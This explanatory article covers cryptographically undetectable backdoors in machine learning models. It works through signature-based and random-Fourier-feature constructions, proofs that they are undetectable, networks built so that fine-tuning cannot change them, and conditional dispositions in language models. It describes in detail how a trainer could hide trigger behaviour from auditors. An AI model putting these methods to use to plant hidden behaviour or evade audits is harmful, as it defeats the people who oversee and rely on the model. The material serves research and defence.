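# Cryptographically undetectable backdoors and what they imply about dispositions trained into a model

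## What does it mean for a backdoor to be undetectable?

A backdoor in a machine learning model is a change that alters the model's behaviour on inputs carrying a trigger and leaves it nearly unchanged on other inputs. For years, researchers published ways to plant backdoors, others published detectors that caught them, and new attacks then evaded those detectors. In 2022 a team of cryptographers asked whether a backdoor could escape every efficient detector, including those that nobody has written yet. They proved that in some settings it could, provided that certain problems underlying modern encryption are as hard to solve as they appear.

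*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) starts with a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests it on applications with known outcomes that it kept back, and the classifier does well. But Snoogle has built in a way to turn any refusal into an approval with a tiny edit to the application, for example in the last digits of the amount, and it sells this edit to applicants as a "profile-cleaning" service. The bank's test misses this because the applications it kept back almost never contain the edit. The bank would like to know whether a cleverer test would do better.

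### Train, Backdoor and Activate

The formal version has three algorithms. Train is the honest procedure: it draws labelled examples from a data distribution D and returns a classifier h, which maps each input to +1 or −1 (approve or refuse). Backdoor draws from the same D but returns two things, a classifier h̃ and a backdoor key bk. Activate takes an ordinary input x together with the key and returns a new input x′ such that

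‖x − x′‖ ≤ γ and h̃(x′) = −h̃(x),

where γ is a fixed limit on the size of the edit. Snoogle runs Backdoor once, delivers h̃, keeps bk, and runs Activate for each paying customer.

The definition so far doesn't require the backdoor to be hidden, so a plain line of code reading "if the amount ends in 37, approve" would nearly qualify. Undetectability adds the requirement that the classifiers produced by Backdoor be indistinguishable from those produced by Train. Activate must still work, because otherwise a "Backdoor" that simply ran Train would be perfectly undetectable but give nobody any power.

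### How much better than guessing?

A distinguisher is any test that takes a model and labels it "backdoored" or "clean". Its advantage is the difference between how often it labels models from Backdoor "backdoored" and how often it does so for models from Train. If a test flags 53% of backdoored models and 50% of clean ones, its advantage is 0.03. A test that flags every model catches every backdoor, but its advantage is zero because it flags clean models just as often.

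*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) defines the same quantity using a game. A referee flips a fair coin to decide whether to give the distinguisher a clean or a backdoored model, and the distinguisher guesses which it received. The advantage is |2 · Pr(correct guess) − 1|. The test above guesses correctly 51.5% of the time. On the paper's own backdoored image classifiers, three published detectors had a mean advantage of 0.12, or 56% correct guesses.

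The original definition is stricter than "close to guessing". It requires the advantage to be negligible, meaning that it eventually falls below 1/p(n) for every polynomial p, where n is a security parameter, such as key length, that sets the scale of the construction. By this standard 2⁻ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. The strictness matters because an advantage of 0.03 is nearly useless on one model but not on many. If Snoogle sold independently trained, backdoored models to all its clients, an auditor who pooled the verdicts on a few thousand of them would see the difference clearly. A negligible advantage stays negligible after any feasible amount of pooling. Choudhary and colleagues prove the weaker result that the advantage tends to zero as the network gets wider, without giving a rate.

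The distinguisher only has to be efficient, meaning that its running time grows at most polynomially with n. It can use any strategy and any knowledge of the method. Choudhary and colleagues assume a defender who knows the attack algorithm and lacks only the attacker's random choices, the trigger and the target class.

Proofs of undetectability can cover tests that do not exist yet because the proofs are conditional. They show that any efficient distinguisher could be converted into an efficient solution to a problem that cryptographers have long failed to solve. One such problem is finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. New encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers rely on its difficulty. A more general assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks,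 Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* compares the idea to a loaded die. Enough rolls usually expose the loading, but mathematicians can construct pairs of distributions that no known feasible procedure can tell apart, even though they differ in important ways.

Nobody has proved these problems hard, so "undetectable" is short for "undetectable unless a widely trusted assumption fails", which is about as strong as guarantees get in cryptography. The guarantee also applies only to large parameters. In *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026) built one of the 2022 constructions in ordinary Python, with inputs of up to 128 dimensions. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but they note that the hardness results do not guarantee undetectability at those sizes. Passing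 a few fixed tests is some evidence that the construction works as described, but not much evidence about what a determined cryptanalyst could do.

### Queries, weights and unlimited computation

Clients differ in how much of a model they can examine. A company with no machine learning staff may only be able to feed inputs to the finished model and look at the answers. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient distinguisher with this kind of access can tell the backdoored model from a clean one. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve this for any model by adding a hidden check for a digital signature, though someone who inspected the network's internals might find the check.

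A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when given the model's full description, including its weights. Such a backdoor is also black-box undetectable, because anyone who has the weights can also query the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that white-box undetectable backdoors can be planted in two kinds of simple network with one hidden layer, by tampering with the random numbers that training starts from.

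Both notions limit the distinguisher's computing time. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) drops that limit. It measures the total variation distance between the two distributions of models, which equals the largest advantage any distinguisher could reach with unlimited computing power. It calls a backdoor statistically undetectable if this distance shrinks to zero as the model grows. The paper's backdoor sits in a random first layer that compresses n input numbers to m, and the distance is √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors. With a million inputs compressed to a hundred, the formula gives 0.01.

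This guarantee is not strictly stronger than white-box undetectability in the 2022 sense, because it covers distinguishers of any computational power but allows them a larger advantage. Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test, which adds up the squares of the first layer's entries, with an advantage of order √(m/n). That advantage is tiny for a wide enough layer but not negligible.

A distinguisher with unlimited time could search through every possible key, but finding one that works would not show that the model has a backdoor, because the same search would nearly always succeed on a clean model. The key in this construction is a vector that the first layer maps almost to zero, so adding it to an input barely changes the output. Almost every random matrix of the relevant shape has such vectors. The dishonest trainer's advantage is knowing one, since no efficient procedure could find it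 from the matrix.

A backdoor can also be non-replicable, meaning that seeing triggered inputs does not help anyone without the key to make new ones. The random-feature constructions lack this property because Activate always adds the same fixed vector to the input. A Snoogle customer who has an application from before and after cleaning can subtract one version from the other, recover the key and start selling the same service. The formal definition compares two adversaries, one who has only the model and one who may also request triggered versions of many inputs of their choice. The second must be at most negligibly better at producing a new triggered input. The definition is comparative because many classifiers can be fooled by small edits even without a backdoor, and nobody can promise that outsiders will fail to find those edits. The signature construction is non-replicable.

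### Undetectable compared with what?

All of these definitions compare two distributions of models, so a single set of weights can be called undetectable only relative to the honest training procedure it supposedly came from. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis et al., 2024) therefore defines a backdoor as undetectable "with respect to the training procedure Train".

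Collins and colleagues found that two clean models of the kind they studied, trained from independent random numbers, make unrelated decisions on individual inputs. They therefore had to compare how often each model predicted each class instead of checking whether the models agreed input by input. An auditor needs to compare a suspect model with the reference distribution, the range of models that honest training could have produced, because disagreement with a single clean model isn't evidence of a backdoor.

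Whether a backdoor counts as undetectable can depend heavily on the honest procedure chosen for comparison. Bogdanov and colleagues require the honest model to have a frozen, random first layer. They also observe that in the construction of Kalavasis and colleagues, even the honest models contain obfuscated circuits, which are programs rewritten to conceal their workings. A bank that had ordered an ordinary network would question a model containing such circuits, whether or not it had a backdoor.

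Models downloaded from a public repository raise a harder problem, since their weights have no agreed distribution. Choudhary and colleagues construct one by taking a clean model and adding random noise to some of its weights, calibrated so that every classification stays the same. The noisy models serve as the reference. They argue that whether a model has a backdoor depends only on how it classifies inputs, so any sound detector must pass the noisy models as clean. It must then also pass the backdoored models, because no efficient test can tell the two groups apart. I think this argument is right if the question is whether a model contains a backdoor.

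It offers less protection against an auditor who checks whether the weights came from the stated training pipeline, because ordinary training does not add that noise.

### Why triggered inputs must be rare

An undetectable backdoor must rarely be triggered by accident. Suppose clean loan classifiers are right 99% of the time, and 5% of ordinary applications happened to carry Snoogle's edit and received the wrong answer. The backdoored classifier's accuracy would drop to about 94%, and a few hundred test cases would reveal it. If 1 application in 1,000 carried the edit, the bank would need something like 100,000 labelled cases to separate the extra errors from the usual ones. That is a lot of data, but the number of cases needed grows only polynomially as the edit gets rarer, so an efficient test still exists. To escape all such tests, the share of triggered inputs in ordinary data must shrink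 faster than any polynomial rate. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore require backdoored inputs to have "vanishing density" in D.

Triggered inputs can be extremely rare and still lie close to every ordinary input. Suppose the trigger is a secret 128-bit code written into the least significant bits of an input. A random input contains the code with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, so ordinary testing will practically never find it. But the key holder can write the code into any input by changing at most 128 bits.

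The argument assumes that clean models are reliably accurate. If accuracy varies between honest training runs, say from 98% on one to 99% on the next, an accuracy test cannot detect a backdoor that lowers accuracy by 0.1 percentage points.

### What the attacker controls and what the auditor inspects

Snoogle writes the weights of the model it delivers, which is the most power an attacker can have. The signature construction uses this power to rewrite a finished model and doesn't need the training data. A contractor who must run the client's algorithm on the client's data has less control but can still choose the supposedly random numbers, which is all the random-feature constructions require. In data poisoning, the attacker can only add or alter training examples, and someone else's training procedure turns them into weights. Choudhary and colleagues note that poisoning influences the model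 only indirectly and can leave separable traces in its internal representations. Goldwasser and colleagues had already judged, from detection methods based on such traces, that poisoning would likely not be undetectable. These judgements are based on known attacks and defences, and no theorem proves them.

An auditor may inspect the data, the training run or the finished model. Black-box and white-box undetectability concern the finished model, although the random-feature guarantee also holds when the distinguisher has the training data. For the training run, cryptographic protocols let a trainer prove that it executed a given algorithm on given data. Such a proof would expose rewritten weights, but it would expose a random-feature backdoor only if it also covered the randomness, for instance because the client supplied the random numbers. It would not expose poisoned data, because the trainer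 would have run the algorithm as claimed.

| Attacker controls | Audit of the data | Audit of the training run | Audit of the finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Finds nothing | Exposes the substitution | Depends on the construction |
| The random choices | Finds nothing | Passes, unless it certifies the randomness | No efficient test succeeds against the random-feature constructions |
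| The training data | May find the altered examples | Passes | Known attacks can leave traces |

This scheme does not cover records of the model in use. Collins and colleagues point out that a key holder who keeps adding the same vector to different inputs may leave a recurring pattern in the logs, even if the model itself passes every efficient test.

### Backdoors and dispositions

A disposition is a standing tendency, such as favouring one political party, that can show across many different inputs. Snoogle could have delivered a classifier that was slightly more lenient towards all applicants from one town. They would benefit without editing anything or paying anyone. The leniency would require no key and no Activate, and it would be visible in ordinary applications, where a backdoor must have almost no detectable effect.

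A disposition can also be conditional on a trigger. For example, a model might favour the party only when a certain phrase appears in the conversation. The rarer the trigger, the more the disposition resembles a backdoor. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) considers the extreme case, in which a function is changed on one randomly chosen input and stays the same almost everywhere else. A rare phrase is close to this case, even if it causes a broad change in behaviour. But a trigger can also be a feature that many inputs share. If the trigger is any question about an election, ordinary testing will activate it often.

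A disposition that shows up often is easy to measure, but it can still be hard to attribute to tampering. Suppose an auditor asks a model 1,000 matched questions and it sides with the party in 55% of them. The sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the lean is probably real. If clean models all land within a point of 50%, the auditor has good reason to suspect tampering. But if honest training produces models anywhere between 44% and 56%, depending on the random numbers it starts from, a clean model could easily have the same lean, and asking another million questions would only measure that lean more precisely.

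## How can a digital signature hide a backdoor in any model?

The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues changes a model's answer only on inputs that nobody can produce without the key. An auditor could query the model for years without seeing the change, whereas a political lean shows up in answers to ordinary questions and can be measured. To plant the backdoor, the attacker needs only a finished classifier and some spare room in the input.

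### Signing and verifying

A digital signature is a string of bits that proves who approved a message. Software companies use signatures to show that an update came from them. A signature scheme has three algorithms. Gen creates a pair of keys, a secret signing key sk and a public verification key vk. Sign takes sk and a message m and returns a signature σ. Verify takes vk, m and σ and either accepts or rejects. Anyone can run Verify because vk is public, but only the holder of sk can make a signature that it accepts.

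Cryptographers define the security of a scheme with a game. An attacker receives vk and may request signatures on any number of messages. It wins if it then produces a new message-signature pair that Verify accepts. A scheme is strongly unforgeable if every efficient attacker wins with only negligible probability. "Strongly" means that a new signature on a message the attacker already had signed also counts as a win.

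Digital signatures suit a backdoor well because the model needs only the verification key, vk, to recognise a trigger. Making a trigger takes the signing key, sk, so anyone testing the model without sk should never come across one.

### A checksum almost works

Goldwasser and colleagues first build a simpler backdoor without any cryptography. They divide the d numbers of an input into n groups and choose a secret string of n random bits. In each group they count the numbers that are zero or more and record 0 if the count is even or 1 if it is odd. The checksum passes if the resulting n bits match the secret string. An added piece of network computes the checksum alongside the original classifier. The model outputs the original classifier's answer if the checksum fails, and the sign of the input number at a position chosen in advance if it passes.

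Each group matches with probability 1/2 over the choice of the secret string, so any given input passes by accident with probability 2⁻ⁿ. But the key holder can make any input pass by flipping the sign of one number in each group that fails to match, which takes at most n flips, plus one to set the desired answer. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest n = 2,048 as an example, for inputs with many more than 2,048 numbers.

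A short secret doesn't work nearly as well. *Interactive Simulations of Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bajcsy and Bros, 2024) describes a web playground for tiny networks that sort points in a plane into blue and orange. One demonstration reduces a coordinate of each point to a checksum between 0 and 255. When the secret was set to 113, the labels of 13 test points switched although nobody had edited the points. In another, moving one coordinate of a blue point by less than 0.00000002 flipped its label.

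Others can copy even a long checksum, which is a serious weakness. Anyone who reads the network can read the secret string and make new triggers. They may not even need the network. Parity is a linear operation on bits, so with enough triggered inputs they can recover the groups and the secret using textbook linear algebra. Snoogle's customers could pool their cleaned applications, recover the secret, and sell the same service themselves.

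### Putting a signature in its place

The second version treats the input as a string of bits with three parts: w, which is most of the application, a single bit y for the desired answer, and a block σ as long as a signature. The backdoored model is

h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if Verify(vk, (w, y), σ) accepts, and h(w, y, σ) otherwise,

where h is the original classifier. The backdoor key is sk. To get an applicant approved, Snoogle leaves w alone, sets y to 0, signs the pair (w, y) and writes the signature into the last block. The edit changes at most n + 1 bits, where n is now the length of the signature.

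Changing those bits must not attract notice. Ed25519, a common signature scheme, produces 512-bit signatures, which are far too long to fit in the last digits of a loan amount. Snoogle would need a larger input, such as a scanned document attached to the application.

The verifier can itself be part of the network, since any circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates has an equivalent neural network of the same depth. Verification circuits can be deep, so Goldwasser and colleagues lengthen the signature to include a transcript of the verification. The network then only has to check all the steps of the transcript in parallel and combine the results with one large AND. With certain lattice-based signatures, a classifier of depth d becomes a network of depth max(d, 4). Later researchers compiled cryptographic circuits into transformers, the networks behind language models. In all these cases someone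 writes the verifier directly into the network. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a model could not learn the verifier from poisoned labels.

### From a difference to a forgery

The proof of undetectability starts from the fact that h and h̃ agree on every input without a valid signature. Suppose an efficient algorithm A, given the full description of h̃, could find an input on which the two models differ. Someone who knows only vk could then forge a signature as follows:

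1. Train a classifier h honestly.
2. Attach a verifier containing vk to obtain h̃. This step uses no secret.
3. Run A on h̃ to find an input on which h and h̃ differ.
4. Read the message (w, y) and the signature σ off that input.

Verify must accept this pair, because otherwise the two models would have agreed. The forger never requested a signature, so the pair is a forgery. If the scheme is unforgeable, a forgery occurs with only negligible probability, so A can succeed with only negligible probability.

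The backdoor is therefore undetectable in the black-box setting. A distinguisher that can only submit inputs gets the same answers from h̃ as from h until one of its inputs contains a valid signature, so its advantage is at most its chance of forging one. Since h came from the honest training procedure, an auditor should expect a clean model to give answers that match h's.

The argument doesn't depend on how the distinguisher picks its inputs, so it also covers searches for adversarial examples, which are small edits to an input that make a classifier err. If an honest training procedure produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, the backdoored version would pass every efficient robustness test, even though the key holder could reverse its answer on any input with a small edit.

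The backdoor also leaves accuracy almost unchanged. If the two models' accuracy on ordinary applications differed by 0.1 percentage points, they would disagree on at least 1 application in 1,000, and each of those would contain a valid signature. The bank could then forge signatures by taking them from applications in its own files.

All this requires only that one-way functions exist, which is about the weakest assumption in cryptography. Cryptographers showed around 1990 how to build strongly unforgeable signatures from any one-way function. If somebody broke one signature scheme, Snoogle could switch to another.

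### Why customers cannot resell the service

A customer who bought a cleaned application cannot copy its signature into someone else's. Snoogle signed the rest of the application along with the desired answer, so the signature would fail on any other application.

To prove non-replicability in full, Goldwasser and colleagues suppose that an outsider who can request triggered inputs has found a new pair of nearby inputs that the model classifies differently. The altered input in that pair cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery, so the pair must exploit an ordinary weakness of the classifier. The proof requires strong unforgeability because under a weaker guarantee the outsider might turn one valid signature into another on the same message and so obtain a new trigger.

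Someone who had never seen a triggered input could have found the same weakness. They would create their own signing and verification keys, put the verification key into the model, and use the signing key to answer the outsider's requests. The pair of inputs that the outsider finally produced would not rely on any signature, so it would work on Snoogle's model too.

### What a reader of the weights can find

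Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the verifier, so an inspector may recognise a block of weights that computes a known verification algorithm. No honest training run would have produced that block.

But the inspector still can't make a working trigger. In the forgery argument, A already has the full description of h̃, including vk, and vk doesn't help with signing. The inspector could report the tampering and perhaps cut the block out, but could not demonstrate the backdoor by turning a refusal into an approval. The inspector could also run Verify on every past application in the bank's records and identify each customer who had used the service.

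### Bits and real numbers

The proof assumes that inputs consist of bits, but neural networks accept real numbers. In the lecture *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Shamir shows why this matters with the expression ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. On inputs of 0s and 1s, it works like a combination lock, giving 1 for the combination 1, 0, 1 and 0 for all others. Finding the combination of such a lock with n bits takes on the order of 2ⁿ guesses with binary inputs, but only n with real numbers. The attacker sets every input to 0.5 and then raises one input at a time by n. For the three-bit lock, raising x₁ to 3.5 gives 2.5, so the first bit is 1. Raising x₂ to 3.5 gives 0, so the second bit is 0.

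In the full paper, also called *Deep Neural Cryptography*, Gerault, Hambitzer and colleagues (2026) used such inputs to break straightforward network versions of encryption algorithms. Their attack on AES-128, a standard cipher, succeeded every time. To fix this weakness, they proposed adding a constant number of layers that push each input towards 0 or 1 and force the output to zero if any input is too close to the middle. Shamir argues that with this fix, anyone who found a real-valued signature that passed could also find an ordinary binary forgery.

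Computers store real numbers with limited precision, though, and in *Cryptanalysis of Deep Neural Cryptography*, Kim and Lee (2026) found an input value that the repair fails to round to a bit. They used it to recover the first-round key of the protected AES-128 network with 128 queries in all four number formats they tried. They blocked the attack with a further fix but left open whether the whole construction can be proved secure at finite precision.

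These attacks do not break the signature backdoor, because they extract secret keys and a signature verifier contains only a public one. But they show that a proof about bits needs extra work before it covers a verifier built from ReLUs. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest reading the sign of each real-valued input as a bit. A unit with a hard threshold can do this exactly, but a ReLU network is continuous, so its output cannot jump from 0 to 1 when the input changes sign.

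### Weights that further training cannot move

A client who fears a backdoor might train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt it. Training normally uses gradient descent, which calculates the derivative of the loss (a measure of error) with respect to each weight, or how fast the loss changes as that weight changes, and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. If all these derivatives are zero, the weights don't change.

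Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training by the client. The client cannot make valid signatures, so the verifier's output stays off for all the client's training data. If the verifier's last unit is a ReLU or a hard threshold, the derivatives for its weights are then zero, and training leaves them unchanged. The classifier beside it can still learn as usual.

Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a much more general result. Any network N of depth d can be rewritten as a network N′ of depth d + 1 that is about three times as large, gives the same output on every input, and has a zero gradient for every loss function. N′ consists of three copies of N, which share the same input, and a final unit that takes a majority vote. If the copies output v₁, v₂ and v₃, each 0 or 1, the final unit outputs 1 when

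v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 3/2.

Changing one weight inside a copy can change only that copy's vote, and the other two still form a majority. Small changes to the final unit's weights don't affect the output either. The three copies always give the same output, so their sum is 0 or 3, and any threshold between those values gives the same result. The network's output therefore has a zero derivative with respect to every weight, and by the chain rule so does any loss computed from it. Gradient descent leaves N′ unchanged, whatever the data and however many steps the client runs.

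The proof relies on identical copies and votes of exactly 0 or 1, which Snoogle builds in by hand. Ordinary training does not produce weights with these features. Fine-tuning works because the output of a typical trained network varies smoothly with its weights, and new data nearly always gives a non-zero gradient. If the final unit averaged three smoothly varying scores instead of counting votes, all three copies would learn. So the theorem shows that someone who writes the weights can protect any behaviour from gradient descent, but it gives no reason to think that a behaviour learned by gradient descent is protected in the same way. Whether a political lean survives further training has to be tested by experiment.

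N′ would also look odd to a client who tried to fine-tune it, because the loss would never change on any data. The theorem covers only gradient descent. Altering weights in two copies at once can change the vote, so pruning, for example, might still damage the backdoor. For the random-feature backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues leave persistence as an open question, and Collins and colleagues did not test it in their implementation.

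### A working version for images

Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025), in *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, built a signature backdoor for image classifiers. They placed a verifier next to ResNet-18, a standard image network, and hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of an image's pixels, where people cannot see them. When the signature is valid, the verifier swaps the score of the network's top class with that of a wrong class. They tested the backdoor on CIFAR-10 (small images, 10 classes) and ImageNet (larger images, 1,000 classes).

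| Images | Clean model | Signature in the wrong pixels | Valid signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.26% correct | 92.29% | 0.80% |
| ImageNet | 80.11% correct | 80.11% | 1.03% |

The ImageNet figures were the same with Ed25519 and with Dilithium2, a scheme designed to resist quantum computers. A Dilithium2 signature has about 19,000 bits, too many for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 colour values.

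The main drawback is that the backdoor slows the model down. With Dilithium2 on ImageNet, extracting the message and signature took up to 25.8 times as long as ResNet-18 needs to classify a normal image. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks, and Ngo and colleagues expect parallel decoding to reduce it. Their algorithm checks every image for a signature, so a client who knew how fast ResNet-18 normally runs could become suspicious without ever finding a trigger. The definition of black-box undetectability covers only the model's answers, not how long they take.

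This design also differs from the 2022 proof, in which Goldwasser and colleagues sign the rest of the input. Ngo and colleagues instead sign a text of the attacker's choosing together with the image's true label, and nothing in their published algorithm ties that message to the particular image. Although they describe the backdoor as non-replicable, someone with one triggered image could apparently set it off again by copying that image's least significant bits into another image of the same size. Signing the remaining bits of the image as well would prevent this.

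Ngo and colleagues also use the same mechanism for honest purposes. In one, the owner of a model gives an auditor a set of signed images with unusual labels, so that the auditor can later check whether a suspect service is running a stolen copy. The marked model gave the expected label every time when the signatures were valid, but without valid signatures it did so for 14% of the images on CIFAR-10 and none on ImageNet. These uses also depend on outsiders having only query access, because the verifier is a separate block beside the network that anyone with the complete model could see and remove.

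## How can a backdoor stay hidden when every weight is visible?

The signature backdoor adds a verifier to the network, and an inspector who has the weights can find it. To get past that inspector, Snoogle would have to deliver a network with no extra parts, whose weights look honestly trained. Goldwasser and colleagues found a way to do this for networks that contain a large block of random numbers. Honest training never changes these numbers, so an inspector expects them to have no pattern. Snoogle can give them a pattern that no known efficient method would find.

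### Random Fourier Features

Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced Random Fourier Features in 2007 as a cheap substitute for kernel methods, which classify an input by measuring its similarity to the training examples. Those comparisons become expensive when there are many examples. The cheaper method passes each input x through m random waves, called features:

φᵢ(x) = cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + pᵢ)).

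Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. The entries of gᵢ are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), and the phase pᵢ is a random number between 0 and 1. The classifier takes a weighted sum of the features and outputs its sign:

h(x) = sgn(w₁φ₁(x) + … + wₘφₘ(x)).

This is a neural network with one hidden layer of cosines. Training sets only the output weights w and leaves the randomly drawn gᵢ and pᵢ unchanged, so it is equivalent to fitting a linear classifier, which is fast.

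The number ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + pᵢ is an angle measured in full turns, so adding 1 to it leaves its cosine unchanged, and adding 1/2 reverses the cosine's sign.

### Half a turn

Snoogle starts by choosing a backdoor key, which is a vector bk. It then draws each gᵢ from a doctored distribution in which ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩ is always very close to a half-integer, such as −0.5, 0.5 or 1.5. It does everything else honestly. To activate the backdoor, it adds bk to an application:

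⟨gᵢ, x + bk⟩ + pᵢ = (⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + pᵢ) + ⟨gᵢ, bk⟩.

Every wave shifts by a whole number of turns plus half a turn, so every feature changes sign. The weighted sum then changes sign too, whatever the output weights are, and the decision flips.

A toy network has two inputs, three features and output weights 1, 2 and 1. The key is (2, 1) and the application is x = (0.2, 0.4).

| g | Phase | ⟨g, bk⟩ | Turns for x | Cosine | Turns for x + bk | Cosine |
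|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.60 | −0.81 |
| (−0.8, 1.1) | 0.12 | −0.5 | 0.40 | −0.81 | −0.10 | 0.81 |
| (0.9, −0.3) | 0.14 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 1.70 | −0.31 |

The score for x is 0.81 − 1.62 + 0.31 = −0.50, so the network refuses the loan. For x + bk, the score is −0.81 + 1.62 − 0.31 = +0.50, so the network approves it. The same key reverses the decision on any other application, so it also turns approvals into refusals. Adding it twice restores the original decision.

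The network does the same arithmetic on triggered and ordinary inputs. No step checks for the key, so an inspector has no suspicious block to find.

In the full construction, each inner product is only within d⁻ʳ of a half-integer, where r is a constant that Snoogle chooses. These errors can add up across m features to about √m · d⁻ʳ when the vector of output weights has length 1. The decision is sure to flip only if the original score was further from zero than that. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the classifier never gives a valid input a score too close to zero. They note that the attacker could use standard methods for finding adversarial examples on inputs near the boundary.

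### Gaussian pancakes

Honest draws of gᵢ, plotted as points in d-dimensional space, form a round cloud. The doctored draws lie on thin parallel sheets at right angles to the key. Bruna, Regev and colleagues (2020), in *Continuous LWE*, call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". If the key has length γ, the sheets are 1/γ apart, so a longer key packs them more tightly and makes the cloud look smoother. The security proof requires γ to be at least 2√d. With 100 inputs, a key of the minimum length, 20, puts the sheets 0.05 apart in a cloud several units across.

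A key that long would be a conspicuous edit. If the entries of an application are around 1 in size, the application has a length of about √d, half that of the key. Goldwasser and colleagues solve this by confining the pancakes to a small random subset of the inputs and drawing the other entries honestly. With a million inputs and a key that touches 100 of them, the key has a length of 20, while the application has a length of about 1,000. In general, the size of the edit can grow as slowly as dᵋ for any fixed ε above zero, whereas naturally occurring adversarial examples need edits of about √d. The drawback is that the difficulty of detection now comes from the 100 inputs the key touches rather than the full million.

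### From a backdoor detector to a lattice solver

The proof that nobody can efficiently spot the pancakes relies on a problem called learning with errors (LWE). The task is to find an unknown vector from many linear equations, where all arithmetic is done modulo a whole number q and each answer contains a small random error. Gaussian elimination would find the vector if the answers were exact, but nobody knows an efficient method that works with the errors.

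Bruna and colleagues introduced a version with real numbers, Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE). The solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a Gaussian vector. Either every z is a uniformly random number between 0 and 1, or

z = γ⟨y, u⟩ + e (mod 1),

where u is a secret vector of length 1, e is a small Gaussian error, and "mod 1" keeps only the fractional part. The task is to tell which kind of pairs they are. Keeping only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2 leaves vectors y that form pancakes, with γu as the key. Telling pancakes from a Gaussian cloud is therefore as hard as CLWE.

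Bruna and colleagues proved that an efficient CLWE solver would give an efficient quantum algorithm for lattice problems that cryptographers believe to be hard, such as deciding whether the shortest vector in a lattice is below some length or many times longer. The algorithm would work on every lattice, even if the CLWE solver succeeded only on random instances.

In *Continuous LWE is as Hard as LWE & Applications to Learning Gaussian Mixtures*, Gupte, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan (2022) later found a simpler way to convert ordinary LWE directly into CLWE. The hardness of CLWE can therefore also rest on the weaker assumption that lattice problems are hard for ordinary computers, though for an n-dimensional CLWE problem, those lattices have only about √n dimensions.

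To connect all this to the bank, suppose an efficient distinguisher A could tell backdoored cosine networks from clean ones, given all the weights and the training data. Someone holding m vectors that are either pancakes or honest Gaussians could find out which as follows:

1. Use the vectors as g₁, …, gₘ.
2. Draw the phases and train the output weights in the usual way.
3. Give the finished network and the data to A.

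The network is exactly what honest training produces if the vectors were Gaussian, and exactly what Snoogle would deliver if they were pancakes. So by distinguishing the two networks, A would also distinguish the two kinds of vectors, which would solve CLWE. The argument works for any data and any efficient way of training the output weights, including methods designed to make a linear classifier robust to small edits.

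Gupte and colleagues also proved that CLWE stays hard when the secret has few non-zero entries, and they point out that this permits smaller triggers. Under the stronger but widely held assumption that LWE takes nearly exponential time, γ can shrink to slightly more than the square root of log n.

### Why the covariance reveals nothing

Spectral tests are a common way to look for backdoors. Applied to the random weights, such a test would compute the covariance matrix of the vectors gᵢ and look for a direction with unusual variance. Honestly sampled Gaussian vectors have the same variance in every direction. Pancakes differ from them only along the key, where the sheets are so tightly packed that their overall variance almost exactly matches that of a Gaussian.

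Bruna and colleagues calculated that the difference in variance is of order γ² · exp(−πγ²) in their units. With only 10 dimensions and γ = 2√10, the difference is about 10⁻⁵³. An estimate of the variance from N vectors has an error of about 1/√N, so the auditor would need a network with more than 10¹⁰⁰ features to detect the difference.

They also ruled out a much broader family of tests, called statistical query algorithms, which use only approximate averages of chosen functions over the vectors. At the key lengths the backdoor uses, any such algorithm needs exponentially many queries. This result requires no unproven assumption.

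The pattern is nonetheless large in statistical terms. If the noise is small, the total variation distance between the distributions of a single doctored vector and an honest one is more than 1/2. An auditor with unlimited computing time could search for a direction along which every gᵢ is near a half-integer. Clean networks of realistic width almost never have such a direction, so finding one would prove tampering, which is not the case for the backdoor of Bogdanov and colleagues.

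The statistical query bound does not cover every algorithm. One exception, a lattice algorithm called LLL, would recover the key in polynomial time if the inner products were exact half-integers. LLL finds whole-number combinations of the vectors that almost cancel out. These combinations are so short that their inner products with the key no longer wrap around modulo 1. Each one therefore gives an ordinary linear equation, and enough of these equations determine the key. A little noise in each inner product defeats this attack because the combinations have huge coefficients, which magnify the noise. Snoogle therefore needs enough noise to stop LLL but not so much that the cosines fail to flip. Noise that shrinks like d⁻ʳ meets both conditions when d is large.

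### Only the random numbers change

Snoogle runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random draw of the gᵢ. It could even give the bank these random numbers afterwards, because the bank has no efficient test to distinguish them from honestly drawn ones.

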